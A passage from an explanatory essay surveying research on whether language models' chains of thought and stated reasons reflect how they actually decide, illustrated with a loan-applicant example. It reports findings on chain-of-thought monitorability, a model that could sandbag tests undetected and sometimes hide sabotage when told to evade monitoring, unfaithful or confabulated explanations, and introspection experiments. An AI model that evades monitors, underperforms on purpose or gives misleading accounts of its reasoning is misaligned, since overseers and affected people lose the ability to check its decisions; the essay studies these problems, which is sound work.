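Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the maximum that measurement noise would allow. A model trained specifically for the task did reasonably well on chains that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a right one. The study didn't test human readers. People may be better at this, but in the geometry problem, the wording gives few clues about which steps mattered.

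This definition of importance can give a step a score of zero even if the model couldn't reach the answer without it. This happens when the model would have taken the step in any case, because the answer is then as probable before the step as after it.

The same problem affects another finding by Du and colleagues. When they switched on the thinking mode of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the share of responses in which the right answer was more likely than not from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But the continuations they counted also contain reasoning, so the model could have been likely to reach the right answer without having found it yet, just as someone with a pencil is almost certain to get 17 × 24 right before working it out.

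A chain can also misrepresent how its steps depend on one another. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) identify the earlier steps that each step presents as its support, then measure how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on the rest of the chain. Suppose a model writes that an applicant rents a flat by the river, that she has been in her job for four months, and that her income is therefore not yet secure. If the remark about the flat makes the conclusion more probable, the model is relying on something that the text doesn't present as a reason.

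Liu and colleagues found more of this hidden dependence when the model was less certain of its answer, but the dependence was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. So a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the steps support one another as they appear to. Their measure takes the question as given, so it wouldn't detect a postcode in the application that affected the advice directly.

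### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A standard language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers to produce each token. Researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in one pass its depth (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If a problem requires more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this limit is a reason for optimism, because long sequences of reasoning must pass through the text, and severe harms such as sophisticated cyberattacks will probably require them.

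METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a prediction of this kind in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave three models mathematics problems that the models consistently failed to solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as a fake record of changes to a program that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers first measured whether a model could use each clue without writing any reasoning. Among 21,272 runs in which it couldn't, they found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

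This standard is fairly lenient, because a chain passes if it meets either condition. METR illustrates this with an invented chain in which the model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. The chain passes because it contains the whole calculation, even though its account of where the calculation came from is false. When the researchers checked only whether the chain mentioned the clue, the models didn't reliably mention it, even when the clue was difficult. The models almost never left out steps they needed, but they could still leave out or misstate where those steps came from. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

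Even so, chains that fail the stricter standard can be informative. METR had another model read the chains without seeing the clues. That model detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly reported a clue in about 4% of the cases without one.

### When part of the computation is never written

A model can take a postcode into account in a single pass, without a long calculation, so METR's result gives the loan applicant little protection. A chain of thought that doesn't mention her address is weak evidence that her address made no difference. The written steps may still be true, and she can check whether they support a refusal, but she can't tell from them whether something else contributed to the decision.

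Models are also becoming able to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence that models that predict text better after the first stage of training can later solve more without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports the same relationship and adds that some changes to a model's architecture also let it solve more without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more intelligent.

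Recurrent depth could allow more unwritten reasoning. A model with this design runs its internal state through some of the same layers several times before it chooses the next token, so it can take more steps in sequence without writing them down. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra that would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Other outlets identified the technique as recurrent depth.

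OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded within days. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he and several colleagues objected that the report had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture and said he expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that he also said the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can take at most about twice as many sequential steps per token as a model from 2023. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes in how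 much their models reason in visible text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage. They found no sign that it concealed reasoning in seemingly unrelated text. Neither the overview nor the description of Astra's training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions recurrent depth.

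Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. The writer Sebastian Raschka similarly argued that a stronger model needs shorter chains because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. This explanation is plausible, and nobody has published evidence that recurrent depth caused the decline. But OpenAI itself found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so it is hard to rule out that architecture contributed. Whatever the cause, the loan applicant cannot read a step that the model no longer needs to write.

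## Do models keep to the reasons they give?

The experiments so far examine what produced an answer. A reason given in one case also has implications for others, so we can test whether the model follows it there. If the model advises refusing the loan applicant because four months in a job is too short, it should also advise refusing the man behind her in the queue, who has been in his job for three months, other things being equal. The bank employee can enter his application to check whether it does.

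The result would matter for both faithfulness and answerability. If the model gave its advice because of the four months, its advice on other applications should also depend on how long people have held their jobs. If it doesn't, the explanation was probably unfaithful. If the explanation also committed someone to a policy on new jobs, advising approval for the man would break that commitment.

But faithfulness and keeping a commitment still don't always go together. An officer who dislikes the applicant's neighbourhood may keep to the four-month standard even though it never influenced him. Or he may admit that he refuses anyone from across the river, which predicts his decisions perfectly but doesn't justify them.

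A failed prediction also means different things in the two tests. If the man with three months in his job gets his loan, a researcher concludes that the explanation of the first decision was wrong, while the applicant may conclude that the explanation was fine and the second decision was wrong. If the man has a guarantor, the bank has kept its commitment, even though its decision surprised anyone who relied on the explanation.

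### Predicting answers from explanations

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* applied this idea to language models in 2023 by measuring how accurate such predictions were. But an observer may predict well without the explanation, simply by guessing that a small change won't affect the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how much the explanation adds. Their procedure has four steps:

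1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, reads the question, the answer and an altered question, and predicts how the first model will answer the altered question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in front of it.
4. The first model answers the altered question, and the researchers check both predictions.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results of five predictors. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six contain records of people, and the models had to predict, for instance, whether a patient had diabetes or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the six sets of records, the altered question was another real record that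 differed in at most two features. This avoids the odd cases that automatic editing can produce, such as an executive on a junior clerk's salary.

Let *A*₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it. The normalized simulatability gain is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, which means the explanation removed a third of the errors. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 is just as large in percentage points but removes two thirds of the errors, so the gain is 0.67. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

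All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but above a modest size there was no clear trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower gain (28.4%) than the much smaller Gemma. For the Qwen models, the explanation in the visible answer helped predictors more than the thinking text did, although the thinking text was over five times as long. This may be because the prompt had asked for the important factors.

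Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer repeatedly to measure the effect. A predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question would have achieved gains of 78% and 91%, while predictors using the explanations gained about 35% for both. A good deal of these models' consistent behaviour therefore doesn't follow from their explanations, at least as the predictors read them.

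One case closely resembles the loan. An employee had worked at her company for less than three years, in an entry-level sales job with a low salary. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 called her short tenure the strongest risk, while Sonnet emphasized her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the altered version, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave, so both kept to their reasons. All five predictors were right about a model's new answer when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

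### How much of the gain is special to the model?

Mayne and colleagues ran this exchange of explanations systematically. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the strongest models in each family, the results were:

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
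| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was more useful than another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but another model's explanation still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Perhaps the models use similar criteria, so that a reason one of them gives is usually a fair guide to the others. Reading any sensible account of the first answer may also help a predictor. Without an explanation, the predictors expected too many changes. Qwen3-32B, for example, predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 20% when it had an explanation.

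Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged knowledge that models have of themselves. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because in the substitute explanations the other model was explaining its own answer. It had not been asked to study GPT-5.2 and explain GPT-5.2's decisions. The same training might also lead a model both to mention tenure and to decide by tenure, without the model using any knowledge of how it decides. The source of the advantage doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the model will keep to its reason.

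### The same dilemma with the genders swapped

These averages hide some bad failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the altered case wrong after reading it. Among the models they list, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The explanation may not always have caused the errors, since the definition doesn't exclude cases the predictors would have got wrong without it.

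In Mayne and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, who include two doctors and an executive. If it swerves, it will kill four women crossing on a red signal, who also include two doctors and an executive. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that swerving would create a new hazard for people who weren't in the car's path, and that keeping to the current course "is generally preferred over swerving". When Mayne and colleagues swapped only the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also reversed its choice, after citing a "principle of not taking active measures to cause direct harm".

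A principle against intervening applies equally to both dilemmas. A person who gave these two answers would have to withdraw one of them, give up the principle or point to a relevant difference. The dilemmas differ only in who is male and who is female. She could say that it is worse to kill women than men, but then she didn't decide the first case on the principle, and she would have to defend a much less attractive claim.

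Both answers spare the women, which may have been the models' real criterion, but two answers are too few to establish that. Each model also answered each version only once, and Mayne and colleagues chose this pair from thousands, so chance could have played a part. Across the dataset, the average gain on Moral Machines was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes records. For all the Gemma 3 models, explanations of the dilemmas made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version. Models seem to keep to their reasons less well in ethics than in medicine, though the dilemmas differ from the patient records in other ways too.

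A model can avoid such inconsistency by giving an explanation that commits it to less. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because it had to choose, and that gender should be irrelevant. That explanation is compatible with either answer to the swapped version. To test it, someone would have to pose the dilemma many times and check whether the choices were arbitrary.

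Mayne and colleagues also give an example in which the explanation may have left out the influence of race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year (the data are from 1994), mainly because she was an executive. It reversed the prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education. The original explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, and because both had changed, we can't tell which one reversed the prediction. Across the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same, but they were more common when education or occupation changed. The models usually had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts in that dataset. This is some evidence against systematic concealment of prejudice, but it doesn't rule out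 unmentioned effects of race in individual cases.

### When people make the predictions

The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. The participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how the model would answer a follow-up question. Then they read GPT-4's explanation and guessed again. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

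Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, the combination Jacovi and Goldberg feared from plausible but unfaithful explanations. Seeing the same question a second time might explain some of the extra confidence, but it could equally explain the small rise in accuracy.

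The participants' notes help explain the result. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but did little when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't discussed. Sometimes they misled participants. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant, but it didn't determine GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, and the participant predicted that answer incorrectly.

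Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation. A weaker judge model improved by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one by about 15, though some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps another model may not help a loan applicant.

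The benefit for models isn't universal either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of behaviour in open-ended cases that didn't involve a table of features. Five observer models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with explanations from Qwen3-8B or the far larger Qwen3.5-397B than without them. The paper suggests that its result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. That is plausible, because a patient's record lists a dozen or so possible factors, so it helps the observer to know which two or three are important, and few real conversations come with such a clear list.

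### Removing the stated ground

A more direct way to test a reason is to take away the fact it relies on, as the applicant does when she hands over a payslip that shows three years in her job. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), each of ten open models had to classify a text, for instance as a favourable or unfavourable film review, and then edit it as little as possible so that its own classification would change. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model to see whether the classification changed.

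The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models first had to name the evidence behind their classification, their edits were smaller and closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the classification less often. Asking for a rationale thus made the explanations more convincing to people but less accurate about the models. Even a successful edit isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge here, because replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change almost any reader's view of a review.

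Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' reasons for rejecting a candidate answer by adding the information they said was missing. He gave models a question with short profiles of several candidates, and asked them to choose one, name one they had ruled out, and state what its profile lacked. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010 and asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. The switch was a mistake, since the question wasn't about that film, but the missing date had evidently affected the model's first choice.

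Adding any sentence might change a model's choice, so Rastogi used several controls. He added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the rejected candidate's profile. He also added each of the two sentences to a candidate the model hadn't mentioned, and repeated the original question unchanged to confirm that the answer stayed the same. In the film example, only the sentence about the director's death changed the choice.

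The next table compares pairs of these edits. "25 to 7" means that in 25 cases only the first edit led the model to choose the edited candidate, and in 7 cases only the second did.

| Comparison | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both added to the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
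| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both added to an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5 |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the rejected candidate against the same sentence added to an unmentioned one | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9 |

The first result, 25 to 7, gives an odds ratio of 3.57. It remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for 12 comparisons, and it didn't depend on any single model. The missing fact did better than the irrelevant sentence in all six comparisons in the first two rows, but only one of the other five (22 to 5) remained significant after the correction, and it depended largely on a single model.

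The strongest result, the 36 to 9 in the last row, did not depend on the sentence's content. An irrelevant remark in a candidate's profile was more likely to make the model choose that candidate if it was the one the model had just rejected. That candidate was probably the runner-up, so a small change could be enough to put it ahead. Without the controls, a researcher could easily have counted such switches as evidence that the stated reason mattered.

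Fluency is also a possible confound. The missing facts came from other profiles in the same question, while nearly all the irrelevant sentences came from elsewhere and read less naturally to the models. When Rastogi kept only the one-third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio for the first comparison fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant. He concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

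The effect was also small. In 594 cases where the model had rejected a candidate over a missing date, supplying the date led it to choose that candidate only 59 times. That doesn't make the other 535 cases broken commitments, because a candidate can lose one defect and still be worse than its rival. But once the date is supplied, the model can't properly go on complaining that it is missing. A more basic problem is that in about 32% of the models' specific rejections, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact, so the complaint was unjustified from the start.

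All six models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Rastogi also asked each question separately, so the models never saw their earlier rejections. His test therefore shows whether the fact affects the choice, but not how a model responds when someone reminds it of what it said.

### Standing by an answer and giving way

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studies how seeing its earlier answer affects a model. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice from an invented second model, along with how often that adviser was supposedly right, and asked for a final answer. Inventing the adviser let them vary the advice as they liked. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the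 other half they replaced it with "xx".

Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. Gemma wasn't just copying what it saw, because when the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one in an easier task, saying which of two numbers was even, it corrected the error about three quarters of the time. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the answer came from another model. Gemma then changed it about a third of the time, whether the answer was visible or hidden.

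Yet Gemma also gave way too easily. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as it should have after contrary advice. A fall of that size would take it from 80% to 37%, and it would switch. It gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. GPT-4o also clung to answers it could see and overreacted to disagreement.

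A speaker has to answer for what she said and not for what a stranger said, so she can reasonably treat the two differently. But her having said something isn't evidence that it is true. Gemma became more confident in an answer merely because it was shown as its own, which is closer to stubbornness than to responsibility. Gemma did change its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate or when its initial confidence was lower, and both of these ought to matter.

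The study provides less evidence about reasons than its title might suggest. The "criticism" was only an opposing answer with a percentage attached, and the models had given no reasons for their first answers, so they had nothing to defend except their choice of a or b. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the behaviour may have changed since.

### A conversation about artificial companions

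In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad challenged a model's reasons directly and judged its replies by Brandom's standard. In November 2025 he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He found four commitments in its answer: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies; that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort"; that they also carry risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy; and that banning them would therefore be disproportionate, so governments should regulate them instead.

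Muhammad's second prompt asked Claude to reconsider in stronger terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice is much weaker if companies manipulate lonely people, and that Claude never explained why the comparison with social media still holds. Both points are reasonable, but he didn't put either to Claude, and under Brandom's rules a speaker may rely on a claim until someone challenges it. Stronger terms without new facts are also a weak reason to change a policy.

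The third prompt, a better test, stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with the claim about comfort. Claude agreed that it would, writing that such evidence would "directly contradict those benefits" and that prohibition would become "more defensible" if the harms were severe and widespread. But it wrote only in conditional terms, and added that the harms might fall mainly on vulnerable people or that better design might reduce them. It never wrote that its earlier claim was false or that it now favoured a ban. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her view without revising its own.

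This reading fits the wording but is probably too severe. Claude had seen no studies, only a user's statement about them, and a careful person might also answer "if that's right, then…". A conditional answer is still a commitment, and someone could have tested it by supplying real studies in a fourth prompt. The claim about comfort also doesn't obviously conflict with the findings, since many things that comfort people are bad for them in the long run. But Claude had accepted that the two conflicted, so it should have either withdrawn the claim or given a reason to doubt the studies, and Muhammad is right that it did neither.

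Hedging of this kind may be a habit of style. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by language models with 150 by people. The models' texts contained twice as much "performed hesitancy", wording that sounds uncertain without saying what is uncertain. But the prompts told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", and the human writers had no such instruction, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

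Muhammad's evidence is a single conversation with one model on one topic. He didn't repeat it or give people the same prompts. He considers the objection that many people would answer just as Claude did, by adopting the new words, hedging about the studies and keeping their opinion. He largely grants this, but replies that Brandom's standard applies to a social practice that extends over time, not to isolated performances. If a person hedges today, her friends can remind her tomorrow of what she said, and she can accept that the correction binds her from then on. Her evasions are lapses within a practice that can repair them. He argues that Claude has no stable score that anyone could hold it to, and that its readers supply whatever continuity there is.

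The reply may be correct, but if so, the three prompts don't prove most of what they were supposed to. If a person could have produced the same transcript and still been bound by it, then the wording of Claude's answers doesn't disqualify them. The difference would have to lie in what can happen after the conversation ends, which Muhammad's experiment didn't test.

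## Can a model know, or learn to report, why it answered?

A model that gives a reason and ignores it in the next case may never have had access to what caused its first answer. People usually assume that speakers can introspect and report why they said something, and they can easily extend that assumption to a program that writes "I". One way to test whether the assumption holds for a model is to compare its account of a computation with the computation itself.

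### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards to a cosine, also traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One approximates the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, which gives about 92. The other uses only the last digits, where 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

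When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no such procedure in the trace. Their method works on a simplified stand-in for the model and gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so it could have missed a carrying step. But the two routes they found are enough to produce the answer.

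The arithmetic in the explanation is correct, and anyone who doubts that the answer is 95 can use it to check. The explanation justifies the answer, but it misreports how the model got there.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts the model until it tends to produce the right digits after "36+59=", whatever internal method it uses. It learns to explain addition by imitating text written by people, who learned to carry at school. No textbook describes Haiku's two routes. Later training on human ratings probably wouldn't correct the explanation, because a rater would see a correct account of how to add and approve of it. The same could easily happen with the loan application, because lenders often cite an applicant's short time in her job and hardly ever cite which side of the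 river she lives on.

### What would count as introspection

A report about oneself can be true without being introspective. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model's statement that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, is accurate but probably ungrounded, because the model learned the phrase in training. The influence of the state on the report must be internal, which rules out a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that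 word, it fails this condition because the tendency alone produced the word. Lindsey concedes that the experiments don't directly show that models meet this condition.

Grounding is easy to overlook because an ungrounded report can be right every time. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes Morris and Plunkett's worry that a model might form a second internal structure that happens to coincide with the state in question, and base its report on that. Suppose the applicant's address did count against her, but the loan model said so only because its training text often mentions that banks discriminate by address. The report would be true, but the model would have written the same thing if the address had made no difference.

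The useful test of a model's explanation is whether it depends causally on the state it describes and goes beyond what an outsider could infer.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Looking Inward* that a model with inside knowledge of itself should predict its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider can. They asked models to predict, without a chain of thought, features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of their response if asked to continue a list of animals. They then gave the same model the original prompt separately and compared its answer with its prediction.

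Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of questions it hadn't trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For comparison with a well-informed outsider, researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time, so general ability can't explain the difference. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35% as its training examples increased.

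In a further experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. If it is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". In the loan case, a model that could simulate its own response to the application with another postcode could report whether the postcode had made the difference.

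The test closest to this one had a negative result. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Models can evidently learn to predict when they will change their answers, but in this test they did so no better than another model. They also did no better than simple guessing at predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. We would expect this if they have to simulate the whole output in one pass.

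Even the positive results may come from similarity rather than introspection. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and each model resembles itself most. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues studied models' judgements about language and found that similarity largely explained models' advantage in reporting on themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later study by Song and colleagues, in which models guessed their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token) no better than they guessed other models'. The modest advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations could also come from similarity.

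### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey's own experiments avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state directly. To obtain the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while telling the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asking whether it detected one.

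The production versions of Claude reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials when Lindsey added nothing. With the pattern added at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text. To check whether the patterns made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to anything, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

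Failures were far more common than successes. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The successful reports also contained details nobody could verify, such as how the thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to reasons. The model was asked to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model normally said this was an accident when asked whether it had meant to say the word. It was more likely to say it had meant to if Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to its activity while it read the sentence. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect.

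The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as grounding requires. But its explanation of why it had thought of "bread" was a confabulation, because the real reason was that Lindsey had planted the word. One such explanation was so odd that the model backed away from it, while another was plausible and the model asserted it confidently. This suggests that a model can have some access to what it was going to say and still invent the reason.

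Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found it in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, with no false alarms under several wordings of the prompt. The base version of Gemma, which had not been through the later stages of training, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

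The same researchers also removed the internal direction that drives Gemma's refusals. At the injection strength they used for this test, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They think models learn during training to deny having thoughts, which would make such denials weak evidence. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that signs of detection inside three open models faded in the final layers, before they could much affect the output.

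### Something unusual, but what?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where someone has tampered with its activity. Singh and colleagues separated the two conditions by adding trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

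Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. The models may have lacked a better option, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular. They don't rule out introspection, and expect training could teach models to tell the two cases apart.

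A person who asks why a model gave an answer wants to know where the answer came from. If a model has been told it is obsessed with bread, its report that something unusual is going on is arguably true. But the report would be of little use to the loan applicant unless it indicated whether the prompt or a researcher caused the unusual state.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have succeeded by using the text, which is also available to an outsider.

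More recent evidence is mixed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed, altered the internal state at different positions, and identified components that influence whether the model reports an intervention and where it says the intervention occurred. This supports a causal link between state and report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) studied planted "pain" states that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could still detect at the point where its answer forms. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore influence a model's behaviour and be available where its answer forms without appearing in its self-reports.

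### Training a model to mention what swayed it

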